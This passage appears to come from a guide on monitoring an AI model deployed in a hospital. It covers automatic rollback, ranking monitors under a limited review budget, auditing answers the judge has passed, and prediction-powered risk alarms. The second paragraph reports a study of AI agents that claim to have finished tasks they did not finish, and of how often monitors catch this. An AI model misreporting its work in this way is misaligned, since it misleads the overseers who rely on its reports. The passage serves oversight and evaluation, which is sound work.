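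Gupta and colleagues suggest letting software revert automatically to an earlier version when the anomaly score stays too high. Whether this is wise depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Showing a telephone number for an hour does little harm if somebody answers the calls, so the hospital could automate that step. It should be more careful about automatically replacing the whole model, because the replacement may have faults that nobody has tested for.

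When staff can review only some of the output, the monitor's ranking matters more than its threshold. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on AI agents that sometimes report finishing a task when they have not. When reviewers could check 10% of the agents' runs, a small classifier based on word frequencies caught 72% of these false successes, and half of its flags were wrong. The best AI model used as a judge caught only 13%, hardly more than the 10% expected from random selection. The classifier needs labelled examples to learn from, so it may do worse on other tasks, but the hospital should compare any judge with a simpler method and with random selection.

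Reviewing only flagged answers would never reveal what the monitor misses. In the earlier example, about 0.6% of the answers the judge passes are unsafe. A pharmacist who reads 200 passed answers each month has a 29% chance of finding no unsafe ones in a given month, but should find about 15 over a year. That is enough to show what kinds of error the judge overlooks, so the hospital can write a new rule for them.

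The alarm can also use the audit's labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this with prediction-powered inference, described earlier, and keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, here 15%. In a simulated decline, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when the monitor used human labels alone. The model's labels shortened the delay by only about an eighth, and the system still made too many errors for some 220 steps.
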